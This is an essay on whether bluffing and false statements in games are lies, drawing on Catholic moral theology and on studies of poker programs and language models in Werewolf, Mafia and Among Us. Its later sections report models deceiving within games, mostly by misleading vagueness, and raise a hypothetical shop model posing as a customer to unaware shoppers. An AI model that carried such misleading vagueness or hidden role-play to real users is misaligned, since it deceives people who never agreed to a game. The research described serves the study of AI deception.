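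Her knowledge of her own hand causes a second problem. Suppose a bet did assert "there are two chances in three that I am strong". A bettor who knew she had nothing would be speaking against her own mind, even though the figure was right for her bets as a whole. Sobel discusses a similar case, in which a weather forecaster announces a 5% chance of rain despite having information that puts it at 95%. Sobel is inclined to call this a lie, though he sees difficulties. So the argument from true probabilities cannot clear the bluffer under Aquinas's definition, and she needs the earlier argument that a bet asserts nothing. The probabilities matter more under definitions that require an intent to deceive, because her strategy works even if the caller is never wrong about the odds.

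A bluff that exploits a mistaken opponent is different. Suppose the caller always folds because he believes she never bluffs. She can then bluff with all 50 of her weak hands and win 10,000 chips instead of 7,500. She wins the extra 2,500 because he takes each bet as proof of strength when half are bluffs. He holds a false belief in the ordinary sense, and her plan depends on it.

She still has not lied to him, because she has only bet. How much blame she deserves seems to depend on where his mistake came from. If he is simply timid, she is much like Grotius's man who walks or runs as he pleases and foresees that someone will misread it. If she told him over dinner that she never bluffs, that was a lie, and she profits from it when she later bets. Many players do something in between, such as showing their cards after winning with strong hands and hiding them after bluffs. This resembles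 the deception that Tollefsen allows, since the opponent draws a false conclusion from the real cards he is shown.

The same choice arises in designing poker programs. In an honours thesis, Li (2026) points out that an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent but may not win the most from a weak or predictable one. Li describes a program that moves between safe play and play that exploits the particular opponent.

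### How Libratus and Pluribus came to bluff

A program can learn to bluff without anyone telling it to. Suppose a program plays both sides of the example and begins by never bluffing. Its calls always lose, so it starts to fold. Every weak hand it checked would then have won 100 chips with a bet, so it starts to bluff. Once bluffs make up more than a third of its bets, calling becomes profitable, so the program calls more often and its bluffs start to lose. The two frequencies keep rising and falling in response to each other. With the method that Libratus and Pluribus used, the frequencies averaged over all of training approach one third for bluffs and one half for calls.

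Full poker is much larger. According to Li and colleagues, the game tree of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, the standard test for poker programs, has more than 10^164 points, and Libratus needed over 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Such programs first solve a simplified version of the game that groups similar situations together. Libratus also searched during play, recalculating the rest of the hand in finer detail. Such a search must consider every hand the program might hold, not just the one it has, because the right number of bluffs depends on how many strong hands it would bet the same way.

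In *Poker AI*, Pinheiro (2026) credits the programs Libratus and DeepStack with superhuman play in two-player no-limit hold'em, and Pluribus with extending those advances to games with more players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player will at least break even over time if the players alternate positions. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is how well it played.

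A program that follows a fixed equilibrium strategy bluffs as often against a champion as against a beginner. The strategy is not designed to exploit players' mistaken beliefs, although it can win money from players who hold them. Unlike the caller in the example, who knew the bettor's frequencies, a human opponent could not memorise a strategy that took millions of core-hours to compute. A person facing Libratus could still know that it bluffed and learn roughly how often it did so in common situations. Their remaining errors would come from the difficulty of the game.

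### DeepNash and the hidden piece

Stratego gives players more opportunities to feint than poker does, because they move hidden pieces around in full view. If a player uses an unidentified scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an enemy colonel, the opponent may take it for a general or a marshal, since either would beat a colonel. The feint resembles a bet with the scout as the stake, because the player gains ground without losing a piece if the colonel retreats, but loses the scout if the colonel attacks.

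*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. Its neural network learned both how to set out its pieces and how to move them, and the training pushed it towards an approximate equilibrium. Unlike Libratus, DeepNash learned without any search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible states at about 10^535, which makes Stratego very hard to search.

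A program trained this way needs no special routine for bluffing. If chasing strong pieces with weak ones wins often enough in practice games, training makes the program more likely to do it. If it does so too often, the opposing copy of the program learns to fight instead of retreating. The initial arrangement of the pieces can also mislead, for example by making an unimportant corner look well guarded.

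The *Survey on Self-play Methods* reports that DeepNash ranked third among the professional players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and beat existing Stratego programs in nearly every match.

Stratego has no convention that only strong pieces chase, so the scout's feint is at least as easy to defend as the bet. It is easier to defend than Joshua's feigned flight, because Stratego players know from the start that any hidden piece might not be what it seems.

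### How language models bluff

Language models started playing poker later than specialised programs and still play it less well. Nine chatbots played a five-day tournament, which OpenAI's o3 won by playing most consistently. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the chatbots handled the game well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths.

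Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) give more precise figures in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. They had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against their own near-equilibrium program, GTO Wizard AI, and measured the results in big blinds per 100 hands, corrected for luck. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, more than twice the 65 that a player would lose by folding at every chance. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost only 16.

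The models bluffed poorly because they were too predictable. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it re-raised only with its best hands, so an alert opponent could have worked out what it held. Provost and colleagues found that the models seemed to choose the best action for the cards they held, without considering what other hands they might have played the same way. Bluffing works only if opponents can't tell strong hands from weak ones. In such situations the model's bets reliably indicate a strong hand, but this results from poor play and isn't evidence of honesty.

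The benchmark also understates how easily a good opponent could exploit the models. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so it does not punish a model for taking a sound action too often or too rarely. In the worked example, if the caller calls half the time regardless of how the bettor plays, she wins 7,500 chips per 100 hands whether she makes 25 bluffs, 50 or none, but if she never bluffs and the caller notices, she wins only 5,000.

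Expert help improves the models considerably. Li and colleagues gave them the guide mentioned earlier, along with software that selects relevant advice for each decision and narrows the choice of actions. In tests from May 2026, GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from about 13 big blinds per 100 hands to about 6. Slumbot, a strong older poker program, had lost 19. Without help, the models could explain poker strategy well but often failed to apply it, and they sometimes misread their own cards. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair when it had three fours.

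In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tried training, which improved a model's reasoning about poker but did not make its play accurate enough. The results were much better when they let the model consult an external solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play. The decision to bluff then depends partly on a calculation made outside the language model.

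### What a moralist can say

If a bet asserts nothing, a moralist can judge a wordless bluff much like a feigned retreat. The bettor really puts her chips at risk, just as Joshua's men really withdrew, and keeps her reasons to herself. The object of her act, in the Catechism's sense, is to make a bet that the rules permit, so calling her a liar would be a mistake.

The Catechism counts acting against the truth to lead someone into error as a lie, which is a difficulty for a bluffer, who hopes that her opponent will wrongly fold. The best reply is that a bet is not an act against the truth, since nothing about it is false. A player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate can add that she needs her opponent to be unsure, not wrong. This second reply is weaker, because in any particular hand she would be glad if he were wrong. A player who exploits a mistaken opponent cannot use it and has to rely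 on the first.

Body language is harder to defend than a bet. A player with a full house may groan and shake her head so that the others will bet against her. On one view, a liar invites trust in what he says and betrays it. In the discussion below *A curious poker variant* (Pruss 2025), a reader asks whether communicating a falsehood by body language would also be a lie on that view, and Pruss answers that it would. The groaning player cannot say that she was only setting a price, because the rules give a groan no effect. Grotius would probably excuse her, since he lets people look frightened if they please, and experienced players distrust each other's groans. But a groan is closer than a bet to the false nod that Aquinas condemns.

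The poker program Libratus could bluff only by betting. Leaving aside whether a program intends anything, its bluffs are easier to defend than those of a player who groans to make a full house seem like a weak hand.

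## False statements in games that call for them

A poker player can bluff without saying anything, but some games work only if players say things they believe to be false. In Balderdash, players invent convincing definitions for obscure English words and then try to pick out the real one. In Cockroach Poker, a player holding a cockroach sometimes has to call it a frog. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and must persuade the rest that they don't. When someone asks a mafia member which side she is on, she says "I'm a villager". A bettor can defend her bluff by saying that she only set a price, but the mafia member can't, because she has stated something she believes to be false.

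The Catholic writers who have argued about such cases mostly agree that lying is always wrong. They disagree about which false sentences are lies.

### The strict view

The argument against these players comes from Aquinas and runs as follows:

1. The purpose of speech is to make known what is in the speaker's mind.
2. It is wrong to use a natural power against its own purpose.
3. A player who calls a cockroach a frog says the opposite of what is in her mind.
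4. She therefore does wrong, though only slightly, since she does it for amusement.

Austriaco, a Dominican priest who rejects the conclusion, accepts that Aquinas may have held it. The philosopher John Skalko defends the premise about the purpose of speech. In a passage that Austriaco quotes, Skalko grants that speech has further purposes but denies that they detract "from its primary purpose". For instance, a speaker may encourage a friend by saying encouraging things that she believes. By the same reasoning, a player could try to win only by saying things she believes, which would make Balderdash unplayable. Skalko does not draw that conclusion himself. In *Why the Revised Grotian Definition of Lying Still Fails* (2018), he quotes an opponent's remark that players of games do not expect the truth, but does not comment on it.

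The theologian Janet Smith thinks Aquinas's account of speech is too narrow. In First Things' *Why Tollefsen and Pruss are Wrong about Lying*, she argues that statements also console, encourage and deter people from evil, and that these purposes do not require strict truth. She would infer the purpose of language from how people use it, and she observes that listeners often do not expect the truth and sometimes do not want it. Feser replies that using a power for something other than its purpose is harmless, and only using it contrary to its purpose is wrong. In his view, people may use speech to entertain each other, but a deliberate falsehood defeats its power to convey truth.

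Feser nonetheless exempts obvious jokes and phrases such as "I'm fine, thanks", because by convention people do not use them to report their thoughts. The rules of a game can presumably do the same for "this is a frog", making it a move rather than a report of what the player thinks. In *The Case Against False Assertions*, published in First Things, the philosophers Christopher Tollefsen and Alexander Pruss, who condemn every false assertion, point out that Aquinas also recognised commands, questions, prayers and exclamations, and that his argument about lying concerns only assertions. The strict argument therefore applies to games only if the players assert what they say.

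Tollefsen lets players bluff because everyone expects it, but he forbids false assertion even in games. In an essay that Austriaco quotes, he argues that a lie divides a person's inner self from the outer one and damages the truthfulness through which people form communities. Under his rule, a mafia member could ask why Red has been so quiet but could not assert that she herself is a villager. If saying "this is a frog" counts as an assertion, a Cockroach Poker player would have to name every card correctly, and the other players would soon notice that she always does.

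These reasons seem weaker in games. An actor who plays a murderer also presents an outer self that differs from the inner one, and most people play party games because they enjoy each other's company. If players may bluff because everyone expects it, they should also be allowed to make false statements that everyone expects. Tollefsen could answer that false assertion is wrong even when it fools nobody, but he would then need to show that the player is asserting something.

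### A right to the truth

Smith defends the definition of lying that the Catechism dropped after its first edition, under which a falsehood is a lie only if the listener has a right to the truth. Catholic teaching allows people to kill in self-defence and to take food when they are starving, so Smith asks why it should not also allow a falsehood that protects the innocent. Feser answers that lying is wrong because it misuses a natural power, while killing and theft are wrong for other reasons. He disagrees with Smith but defends her orthodoxy, since some theologians have long held her view and the Church has not condemned it.

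Pruss, commenting on Feser's article, considers whether Catholics who redefine lying still believe what the Church teaches when they say that lying is always wrong. They might not, just as someone who says that Bucephalus was a horse, but explains that a horse is a small breed of cat, does not share our belief about Bucephalus. Pruss finds this a hard question and leans towards a milder view, on which these Catholics use the word "lying" in its ordinary sense but are mistaken about what lying is. They would then agree with the Church that lying is always wrong, though he thinks they would still disagree with the Catechism.

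The definition would not count a bluff at cards as a lie, but it excuses too much. *On the Warranted Falsehood, or in Defense of the Grotian Qualifier* (Vincelette, 2017) reports Tollefsen's example of a man who gambles away $500 of his family's money and tells his son that he gave it to charity. The son may have no right to know about the money, but the father has plainly lied to him.

Vincelette tries to save the definition by adding conditions. A person may tell a falsehood meant to deceive only if an unjust aggressor, knowingly or not, is seeking information he has no right to, and revealing it would threaten grave harm to an innocent person. The speaker must also have a proportionate reason and must first try silence, evasion and other less deceptive means.

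These conditions do not fit games. Nobody at the table is an aggressor, and nothing grave is at stake. Vincelette mentions game-playing as a setting where people do not expect the truth, but he lists it among situations that involve "no grave matter". Read literally, this would mean that falsehoods in games fail his test. He may think that the test does not apply because players do not mean to deceive. He says something similar about a gunman who threatens to kill a man unless the man lies to him. The gunman will suspect that whatever he hears is false, so Vincelette thinks the speaker does not intend to deceive him. But the player who says "frog" usually hopes that someone will believe her.

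Skalko objects that Vincelette has explained when a falsehood is justified, not what a lie is. If a lie is a falsehood told without a good enough reason, lying is wrong by definition, and it makes no sense to ask whether a lie is ever justified. Skalko adds that people could excuse adultery or cheating in exams by redefining them in the same way.

Grotius's original theory offers a better defence of games. According to Vincelette, Grotius saw no lie in the strict sense where the parties have agreed, openly or tacitly, not to reveal certain matters. Cockroach Poker players have made such an agreement about their cards, so a player may misname one. Players may not lie about whose turn it is or who paid for the pizza, because the agreement doesn't cover those matters. The defence therefore depends on what the players have agreed.

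### Words that assert nothing

Stewart Clem, another modern follower of Aquinas, defends play without redefining lying. In a passage Austriaco quotes, he says jokes, acting and imaginative play involve "formal duplicity" but do not go against the speaker's mind, so they are not lies. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is not telling the audience what he believes about himself. If a card game is imaginative play in Clem's sense, a player who says "this is a frog" is not telling the other players what he believes about the card.

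Austriaco has a more ambitious theory. When he arrived in the United States as a student, someone asked him "How are you doing?" and he answered that he was not well. The other student's discomfort taught him that the words were a greeting and not a question. He builds a general argument on cases like this:

1. Speech has several natural functions, and revealing the speaker's mind is only one of them.
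2. The same words can serve different functions in different contexts.
3. A lie is a misuse of one particular function, assertion.
4. Balderdash players all know that they are speaking in order to win, so they assert nothing.
5. They therefore cannot lie while they are playing.

He supports the claim about functions with research on primates, such as the finding that female baboons grunt to make peace after a fight. He also draws on the philosophers John Austin and John Searle, who classified utterances by what speakers do with them. In Searle's scheme, speakers use assertives to express beliefs and directives to try to get the hearer to do something. A doctor who asks a patient "How are you doing today?" wants medical information, and a patient who answers falsely lies. The doctor may greet a colleague with the same words, and a colleague who is ill does not lie by saying she is well.

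Austriaco classes the invented definitions in Balderdash as directives aimed at winning. He says they do not signify at all, so they can be effective or ineffective but not true or false. This goes too far, because a receiver in Cockroach Poker can win by correctly saying that a claim is false, which would be impossible if the claim meant nothing. Some of the primate evidence also counts against his view. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and those calls look very much like signs. Clem avoids the problem by letting the words keep their ordinary meaning and denying only that the speaker vouches for them.

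One of Austriaco's examples creates a further difficulty. A librarian announces that the library is closing in fifteen minutes, partly to get people to leave. Austriaco says she has lied if it is not closing, because her implied request that people leave depends on the assertion. A mafia member who says "I'm a villager" wants the others to vote for someone else, and her claim also works only if they think it may be true.

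The difference has to be in what the hearers may assume. Visitors to a library can take the librarian at her word, whereas everyone who plays Mafia accepts that some players will make this claim falsely. The same point distinguishes the mafia member from Slater's notorious liar, who lies even though nobody believes him. His hearers distrust him because of his record, but they never agreed to let him say false things to them.

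### Telling the truth inside the game

If players cannot lie, it seems they cannot tell the truth either. Skalko raised this objection against earlier writers who held that nothing said to a Nazi at the door is an assertion. Austriaco replies that the context can change several times within one conversation. A coach who exaggerates his team's abilities before a match is encouraging his players, not lying to them. But if a player asks him the score of their last win, a false answer would be a lie. A Balderdash player can likewise pause during the game to tell someone the time.

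This reply covers truths told outside the game, but some games also need players to tell truths inside it. In Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, a player called the Seer secretly learns another player's side each night. When she announces that she has checked Red and that Red is a werewolf, she is still playing the game, and her announcement could not inform the village if talk in the game conveyed nothing.

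A better answer is that the Seer's words give the other players evidence but no guarantee. A werewolf could say the same thing, so the villagers compare her claim with how people have voted and what they said earlier. Her announcement is like a poker bet, which suggests a strong hand without promising one. The rules don't change what her sentence means, but they remove the assurance that normally comes with a sincere statement. The Seer can therefore inform the village, and a werewolf can imitate her without lying.

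This defence has limits. Tollefsen and Pruss, following the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia in First Things, hold that a liar betrays a trust he has invited. Werewolves invite trust, although the other players know the invitation may be false. But a werewolf who swears on her children's lives that she is a villager is offering an assurance from outside the game, so she can no longer defend it by appealing to the rules.

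Skalko also thinks that society's conventions, not the speaker's whim, must decide when a statement counts as an assertion, and Austriaco agrees. Austriaco says that people learn these conventions by watching others, as he learned growing up that a guest in an Asian home always calls the food delicious. Players of a game don't have to rely on watching others, because someone can read out the rules before play begins.

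A convention that only one side knows is not enough to make a false statement acceptable. Feser, who exempts jokes and pleasantries, still thinks it wrong to tell children that Santa Claus exists. The parents may regard this as a game, but the children don't know they are playing.

### From games to spies and the murderer at the door

Austriaco extends his theory beyond games. He argues that rival intelligence services expect each other to deceive, so their officers are playing a bluffing game and the false things they tell each other at work are not lies. He compares undercover police and drug dealers to players of the game Mafia. He also applies the argument to a Dutch citizen who is hiding Jews and tells a Gestapo agent that there are none in the house.

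The table compares the main positions on this case and on the frog. Some verdicts on the frog are inferences from what the writer says about play or assertion.

| Writer | Calling a cockroach a frog in the game | Telling the Gestapo that nobody is hiding here |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | probably a jocose lie | an officious lie |
| Skalko | a lie if the player asserts it | a lie |
| Tollefsen | forbidden if the player asserts it | forbidden |
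| Feser | need not be a lie | a lie, though not a grave one |
| Clem | not a lie if it counts as play | a lie, regrettable but forgivable |
| Vincelette | unclear | not a lie if nothing else will work |
| Austriaco | not a lie | not a lie |

According to Smith, Pruss's own solution to the Gestapo case is that the householder may answer in the agent's language. The agent uses "Jews" to mean despicable people whom he is hunting, so a householder who says there are none in the attic is telling the truth. Smith points out that the householder would still be intentionally deceiving the agent.

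Austriaco's extension is much less convincing than his account of games. The agent has not agreed to play a game. He asks because he wants to know, and he may well believe the answer. He expects some householders to deceive him, but this does not make the exchange a game, just as shoplifting does not become a game when a shopkeeper expects some customers to steal.

Austriaco's evidence for a convention is that even virtuous people approve of telling falsehoods to a Nazi at the door. But Skalko observes that almost anyone would call such a statement a lie, and that most people think lying is acceptable in that situation. Their approval suggests they think the householder is right to say it, not that she has asserted nothing.

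The spies are a mixed case. Two officers who know each other's profession and swap stories at an embassy party are fairly close to being players. But Austriaco's main example is Operation Fortitude, which concealed the Allied plan to land in Normandy, partly through double agents who passed false information to their German handlers. A handler may expect lies from the enemy, but a double agent is useful only while his handler thinks they are on the same side, so the handlers did not know they were playing against their own agents. Undercover police deceive criminals in the same way, by appearing to be their partners.

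The argument would also excuse Christians who denied their faith under persecution, whom the Church has never excused. Skalko asks of Vincelette's theory why the martyrs did not simply deny their faith, since their persecutors had no right to the truth. Austriaco faces the same question, because if a hostile interrogation turns a prisoner's answers into moves in a game, a Christian could have said "I do not believe in Christ" without asserting it. Austriaco could reply that denying the faith is wrong for reasons other than lying, but the words would still have to mean something to count as a denial.

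The householder may still deserve little or no blame. Clem thinks that every response to the Nazi involves some degree of sin, and that the lie may be the least sinful. But unlike players of Mafia, who chose the game and know its rules, the householder cannot defend her lie by saying she was playing, so the players' case does not depend on hers.

### What language models say in hidden-role games

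Language models now play these games in large numbers. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran more than 31,000 games of Werewolf between leading models of early 2026. Each game had two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers, and they instructed every model to put its team's victory above its own survival. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, and they helped their teams both as werewolves and in the honest roles.

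Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lowered their teams' chances of winning when they played the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. This fits the idea that Werewolf players have no guarantee that what the Seer says is true, so the Seer has to earn their belief in other ways. However, the rankings are based on wins and do not measure how often any model said something false.

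For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates. Copies of one model, Llama 3.2, played every role in groups of four to eight. When a player found a body or called a meeting, the survivors spoke for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject. A second model, Gemini, classified the survivors' statements.

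About 98% of the statements were directives, such as a proposal to check a certain room. A proposal like this cannot be a lie, so most of the talk was innocent on any theory. Alibis are harder to judge, and Milkowski and Weninger put them, along with accusations, in a separate category for statements that commit the speaker to the truth of something. This category complicates Austriaco's view that players use language to direct each other and not to assert, which the high share of directives might otherwise seem to support. Impostors made such statements more often than crewmates did, though still rarely (1.7% against 0.5%).

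Outright lies were also rare, making up only 2.2% of the statements classified as deceptive. Equivocation, vague language that misleads while remaining technically true, made up 91.2%. Another 0.7% concealed something relevant, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but none of the three kinds of deception reliably predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but does little to stop them from being vague.

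The figure for falsehoods may be too low. The study gives "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" as an example of equivocation, but the second half would be false if an impostor said it after killing someone in Storage. The figure for equivocation may be too high, because the published scheme has no category for honest statements and some of the vague remarks may have misled nobody.

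If the figures are roughly right, these impostors mostly kept to Tollefsen's rule, which allows deception in games but forbids false assertion. That does not show they were honest, because a model that has learned to avoid false sentences may still be good at leaving false impressions. Outside a game, many of those impressions would be as harmful as lies.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafia members among ten players, and let them choose when to speak. They then asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to name the two mafia members from transcripts with the players' roles removed. For comparison, they also gave it transcripts of 28 games that people had played online, again with the roles removed. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of each successive day, and the table gives its average results.

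| | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that the models deceive better than people do. A gap of about six percentage points could easily be chance with so few games, and it reversed on the fourth day, when only nine games between models and eight between people were still going. The transcripts also differed greatly in style, since the models averaged 110 words per message and the people six. The detector was itself a language model, so the results do not show whether a person would have been fooled.

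The study also counts everything a mafia member says as a lie, because the role is deceptive. This doesn't fit any of the Catholic definitions of lying. A mafia member who says "let's think carefully before we vote" has said nothing false, whatever she hopes to gain by it.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, distinguish more carefully between having a deceptive role and telling a lie. They analysed 5,404 public statements by 12 newer models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, and they say they did not check whether any statement was true. Five language models each judged single statements by ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers. They identified the speaker's side between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

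Those judges may have been detecting differences in role rather than lies, since different roles in the game produce different kinds of talk. A simpler program could tell the villagers' special roles, such as the Seer, from ordinary villagers with about 90% accuracy, even though both are on the honest side. Human raters did find that werewolves explained themselves more than they needed to and worked harder to appear reliable and fair. The models playing werewolves were therefore inviting trust, which is what Tollefsen and Pruss think a liar does. But the other players were also models, and their instructions covered the possibility that a werewolf was speaking.

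### Role-play in Claude's constitution

Companies that train models also have to decide whether lines spoken in a role count as dishonest. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, plays a crucial role in training. The document's honesty rules govern sincere assertions, which Anthropic contrasts with "performative assertions". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples of performative assertions. A model that says "I'm a villager" while playing a werewolf would seem to be making one too.

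This is closer to Clem's position than to Austriaco's. A performative assertion still means what it says, but the speaker does not offer it as their own view. It also differs from the strict reading of Aquinas, which counts a false sentence spoken for fun as a lie. The commentator thezvi has a similar personal code, which permits false words when people have agreed to allow them, as in a game of Diplomacy. It also permits what Aquinas would call a jocose lie, a brief falsehood that sets up a joke, provided that it is harmless and the truth comes out within a few minutes.

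Models raise a difficulty that human players rarely do, because the person who assigns a model its role is often not the person who hears it speak. If all the players in a game of Werewolf have the same rules, everyone who hears a false claim knows that it may be part of the game. But suppose a shop tells a model, in instructions its customers never see, to play a satisfied customer in its chat window. A shopper who reads "I bought these boots last winter and I love them" doesn't know that the model is playing a role.

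## What players consent to, and where the consent ends

A Werewolf player has chosen a game in which some people say false things, so the player can't complain of deception in the way a shopper can who believes a model's invented review. Catholic moralists apply the maxim *scienti et volenti non fit injuria* to such choices, which means that nobody wrongs a person who knows what is being done and is willing. *Injury, Moral*, an encyclopedia article, traces the maxim to a rule in the Liber Sextus, a thirteenth-century collection of church law. The church-law version explicitly covers deceit. Schnorrenberg, in *Institutiones Canonicæ* (1740), words it as "neque dolus", meaning that such a person suffers neither wrong nor deceit.

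In CCEL's *Whether we can suffer injustice willingly*, Aquinas justifies the maxim by arguing that what people own depends on their will, so someone who knowingly hands over more than he owes suffers no injustice. The person who takes it may still do wrong. If a cheat marks the cards and his opponent notices but is happy to lose to him, the opponent suffers no injustice, even though the cheat meant to commit one.

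According to an article on injustice from Catholic Answers, the maxim applies only if the person really knows what he is giving up and nobody forces him to agree. *Injury, Moral* adds that he must be free to give up the right in question. A husband's permission does not make his wife's adultery just, and people who want to die cannot give others the right to kill them.

A follower of Aquinas must accept a further limit on consent. The maxim concerns justice between people, but Aquinas also objects to lies because they misuse signs, and an opponent cannot waive that objection. The players' agreement must therefore make their false statements something other than assertions, and must also make it fair to mislead opponents and take their stakes. A silent poker bluff depends on the agreement only for fairness, but a mafia member who says "I'm a villager" depends on it for both.

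For an agreement to do this, each player should:

- know that deception is part of the game, and roughly what kinds to expect
- join freely
- have the same licence to deceive as the others, or the same chance of drawing a role that has it
- be able to tell when the game is on.

Players can set exact limits on which falsehoods they consent to. Pruss, who thinks falsehoods in Mafia are no more lies than an actor's lines are, imagines a form of poker in which players may say false things only while holding a Joker. If a player says "I have two aces", the others learn only that she has two aces, a Joker, or both. If her claim is false, it is not a lie if she holds a Joker, but it is a lie if she doesn't, even though the game would permit a player with a Joker to say the same words.

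### The gaming contract

When players bet money, the older moralists treated the game as a contract. Slater, whose article appears in Catholic Answers' *Gambling* (2019), reasons that if I may give you my money, I may also agree to give it to you if the cards go against me. He reports that theologians commonly require four things:

1. The stake must belong to the gambler and be his to dispose of. A lawyer may not bet a client's money, and nobody may bet what a spouse and children need to live on.
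2. The gambler must act freely.
3. There must be no fraud, though Slater allows "the usual ruses of the game". Players may hide how many trumps they hold but may not mark the cards.
4. The players must be roughly equal. Two expert whist players should not take the money of two novices.

Father Masterson, writing in a Melbourne magazine in 1901, gives much the same conditions and reports how theologians disagreed about them. His article survives in *Gambling*, part of The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout. Cardinal Lugo says that a man who forces another to play and wins must return the money. Alphonsus Liguori disagrees, because he thinks the loss comes from bad luck or weaker play rather than the threat. But he lets the loser cancel the contract and demand the money back, so the two theologians reach almost the same result.

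They also disagree about unequal skill. Lugo thinks that a player who knows he is much better than his opponent must return what he wins. Ballerini, a later theologian, replies that the loser either knew the difference and accepted it, or did not know and was rash to play. The second half fits poorly with the maxim, which requires real knowledge. Ballerini could say that anyone who plays with strangers accepts that they may be good, which seems right unless the expert has hidden his skill.

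Masterson is surprisingly relaxed about players who hide their skill. He considers a card cheat in a comic poem by Bret Harte, who pretends that he barely understands the game and has twenty-four jacks up his sleeves. Masterson would make him pay for using the jacks but would hesitate to make him pay for the pretence, since respectable players do the same to attract higher stakes and it ought not to fool anyone. This is too lenient, because the pretence takes place while the others are deciding whether to play and for how much, so it affects the consent that is supposed to excuse later ruses.

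Paragraph 2413 of the Catechism, in the USCCB's text, says that card games and wagers are not in themselves unjust, but become unacceptable when they deprive someone of what they need to provide for themselves or others. So a father who willingly bets the rent does wrong, because he cannot consent for his children. The paragraph, which does not mention bluffing, also says that unfair wagers and cheating are grave matter, serious enough for mortal sin, unless the loss is so slight that the loser could not reasonably care about it.

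### Cheating and bluffing

A bluffer and a cheat both want their opponents to make mistakes, but a bluffer relies on an uncertainty that everyone has accepted. Poker players agree that nobody will know anyone else's cards. A player who marks the deck can identify the others' cards while they still can't identify his, and they never agreed to play on those terms.

Masterson says the cheat must repay what he won and also compensate the loser for the chance of winning, which had a money value. This seems too much if the players were equal. If each stakes 100, a fair game gives each an even chance of gaining or losing 100, so returning the loser's stake leaves him no worse off than if he had never played. The extra payment makes more sense if the loser was the stronger player and would probably have won.

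Whether secret collusion is cheating depends on the announced rules. Two poker players who secretly share information are cheating, because the others think they face separate opponents. In the game Werewolf, the werewolves also know each other's identity and work together in secret, but this isn't cheating, because all the players know that there are werewolves and that they do this.

Lying about the rules is worse than an ordinary false statement in play. If an experienced player tells a beginner that a flush beats a full house, then wins the beginner's money with a flush, no rule of the game can excuse the lie, because the beginner has not agreed to the real rules. According to a Catholic dictionary on Bible Portal, a bet similarly binds in conscience only if both sides understand the terms in the same way.

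A player might claim to feel faint so that the others stop the clock, then use the break to work out her next move. She is much like the player who fakes a heart attack. Her claim is an ordinary lie, and it also gives her thinking time that the rules deny everyone else.

A novice's consent is harder to judge. A novice who knows that people bluff, but not how often or how well, probably knows enough to consent to a friendly game for small stakes. The other players don't have to teach him game theory, but if the stakes are high, they should at least not encourage him to think that he can read their bets.

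Children cannot consent to gamble. In CCEL's *Whether one may give alms out of ill-gotten goods*, Aquinas says that anyone who wins money from a minor or an insane person must return it, because they cannot give away their property. He says that someone who, out of greed, entices another person to play and then wins by cheating must also return the winnings. Playing for matchsticks avoids the property problem, but the child still has to understand that a claim such as "this is a frog" may be false. Many young children can learn this in a round or two. Until they do, an adult who fools them is more like a parent telling them about Santa Claus than a player bluffing.

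### Whether everyday life is a game

If bluffing can be acceptable in poker because players know about it, perhaps it can be acceptable elsewhere too, since adults know that people sometimes mislead each other. *The Moral Poker Face* (McBain 2003) discusses an argument of this kind by László Mérő, who combined game theory with Kant's ethics to defend bluffing in everyday life.

A Kantian defence of bluffing could draw on the worked example of the poker bet. Kant asks whether one could want everybody to act on the same principle. If every player always bluffed with a weak hand, the bluffs would stop working, but all players can bluff at the equilibrium rate at the same time.

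McBain objects that the argument relies on players knowing that bluffing is part of the game, which people in everyday life don't know. McBain also argues that even if they did, the resulting strategies would not guarantee an equilibrium.

The first objection is the more important one for consent. Someone who asks a neighbour whether the road is open has not agreed to play a game, and neither has the Gestapo agent at the door. If everyday life were a game, the person asking could not easily leave it either, because he has to ask people things to get by. The objection applies less clearly to bargaining, because many negotiators expect bluffs. The second objection is also plausible. The poker players could calculate their frequencies because both could see the pot and the bet, but neighbours have no agreed stakes from which to work out how often to mislead each other.

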